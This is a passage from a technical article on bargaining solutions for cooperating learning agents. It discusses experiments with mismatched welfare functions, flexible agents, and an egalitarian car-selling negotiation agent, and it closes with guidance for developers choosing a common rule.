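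| First agent's welfare function | Second agent: sum | Second agent: inequality penalty | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same welfare function cooperated well. When the first agent maximised the sum and the second penalised inequality, the score fell to 0.12, but the reverse pairing scored 0.92. Stastny and colleagues observed that agents sometimes mistook the other's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. This probably explains the asymmetry, because an agent that maximises the sum will punish a partner for taking the extra coin, while an agent that penalises inequality will let the partner take it.

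The B-or-S game gives a cleaner measure of what agents lose by following different solutions. Suppose agent 1 follows the Nash solution and plays B or S according to a shared coin, while agent 2 follows the egalitarian solution and always plays S. They match half the time and get 1 each on average. Agent 2 would have got 1.5 if both had followed the Nash solution and 2 if both had followed the egalitarian one. Its loss is at least three times the 0.17 it loses under the Nash solution when its reward for B rises from 1 to 1.33.

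Leaving out the welfare function doesn't solve the problem. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents with LOLA, a method in which each agent takes into account how its own learning affects the other's. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs cooperated. In the B-or-S game, different runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

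The proposed remedy is an agent that accepts several welfare functions. If it detects that its partner is following a different one that it also accepts, it picks again at random instead of punishing the partner. The failing pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent became flexible in this way, and to 0.91 when the first did.

A flexible agent can be exploited, however, because it follows whichever rule its partner insists on. In the B-or-S game, if agent 1 insists on the sum and agent 2 is flexible, they get (4, 1). If agent 2 insists on equality and agent 1 is flexible, they get (2, 2). If both insist, they get nothing. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the developers face the same bargaining problem when they choose how flexible their agents should be.

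These agents were small networks that knew each other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the list of acceptable rules by hand. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of how today's agents would behave, but the argument about flexibility doesn't depend on network size.

### A negotiating agent

Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, trained an agent to sell a used car. The seller will not go below $12,500 and the buyer will not go above $13,500, and neither knows the other's limit. The egalitarian price is $13,000. A language model generates five offers at each turn, and a second network, trained by self-play, helps a search procedure choose among them. In training, the reward for a deal is the smaller of the two gains, made negative if the agent gets less than its egalitarian share.

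In 100 simulated negotiations with GPT-4 as the buyer, the two sides' gains differed by about $120 on average, compared with $570 when a prompted GPT-4 was the seller. More than half the deals split the surplus exactly equally. With 30 human buyers, the average difference was about $300, compared with $610 when GPT-4 was the seller. Shea and Yu excluded conversations in which their software misread or misstated a price, so these figures describe the strategy rather than the reliability of the whole system.

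The experiment can't show whether the egalitarian solution is better than the others. Both sides' payoffs are in money and the possible deals lie on a straight line, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also give $13,000. Shea and Yu prove that the agent reaches the egalitarian solution on average, but they assume that its opponents already aim for an outcome that is symmetric, weakly Pareto optimal and strongly monotone, which by Kalai's theorem is the egalitarian solution.

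The agent is also easy to exploit, and Shea and Yu acknowledge that someone could. On its final turn it offers to sell for $100 above its limit, or accepts any offer above that. A buyer who knows this can hold out and get the car for $12,600, which leaves the seller a tenth of the surplus.

### Which rule suits which situation

If the rewards share a unit, because one developer wrote them all or because they are money, the egalitarian solution is the natural choice. It is the only one of the three under which raising one agent's reward cannot hurt either agent, provided the fallback is fixed and agents can discard reward. The developer should add a leximin tie-break with a margin and check how much the better-off agent gives up. If it regularly gives up 2 units for the other to gain 0.2, the guarantee may not be worth that loss.

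If the agents' rewards are in independent units, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are better suited than the egalitarian solution, which depends on the units. For example, halving agent 1's rewards in the B-or-S game changes the egalitarian agreement from always playing S to a fair coin toss, which raises agent 1's return from 2 to 3 in the old units. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agreements stay the same. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an agent doesn't lose when its own rewards improve, but it can lose when the other agent's do. This solution also requires an extra training run for each agent to estimate its best return. The Nash solution requires only the fallbacks, but they have to be accurate.

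When agents discover new options during deployment, the developer can keep the current joint policy as the fallback. In the B-or-S game, suppose the agents use the fair coin of the Nash solution when agent 2's reward for B rises from 1 to 1.33. The coin now gives expected rewards of (3, 1.67), which is already on the Pareto frontier, so the agents keep it and agent 2 gains 0.17 instead of losing that amount. The drawback is that the final agreement can depend on the order in which the agents find their options, except under proportional solutions.

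While a developer is still revising the reward functions, the right choice depends on the kind of revision:

- A change of unit moves the egalitarian solution and leaves the other two alone.
- Potential-based shaping, which Garrido-Merchán describes, leaves all three alone. It speeds up learning by giving each state a score Ψ and adding γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In a task that never ends, this changes every return from a given start by the same constant, so no gain changes if the developer also recomputes the fallback.
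- A retrained model of people's preferences can change the curvature and move all three.
- A higher reward for one outcome can hurt the same agent under the Nash solution. Before adopting the revision, the developer can compute the agreement with both versions and see whose return falls.

Agents from different developers need a common rule more than they need the best one. The developers should agree on the welfare function, the units, the fallback and a source of shared randomness. They should then test agents from separate training runs against each other, since agents trained together will cooperate under almost any rule. If the developers can't communicate at all, *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. The Nash solution also doesn't require developers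 to agree on units. If they choose the egalitarian solution instead, each can gain by understating its own agent's rewards, so they should set the units using a measure that neither controls.
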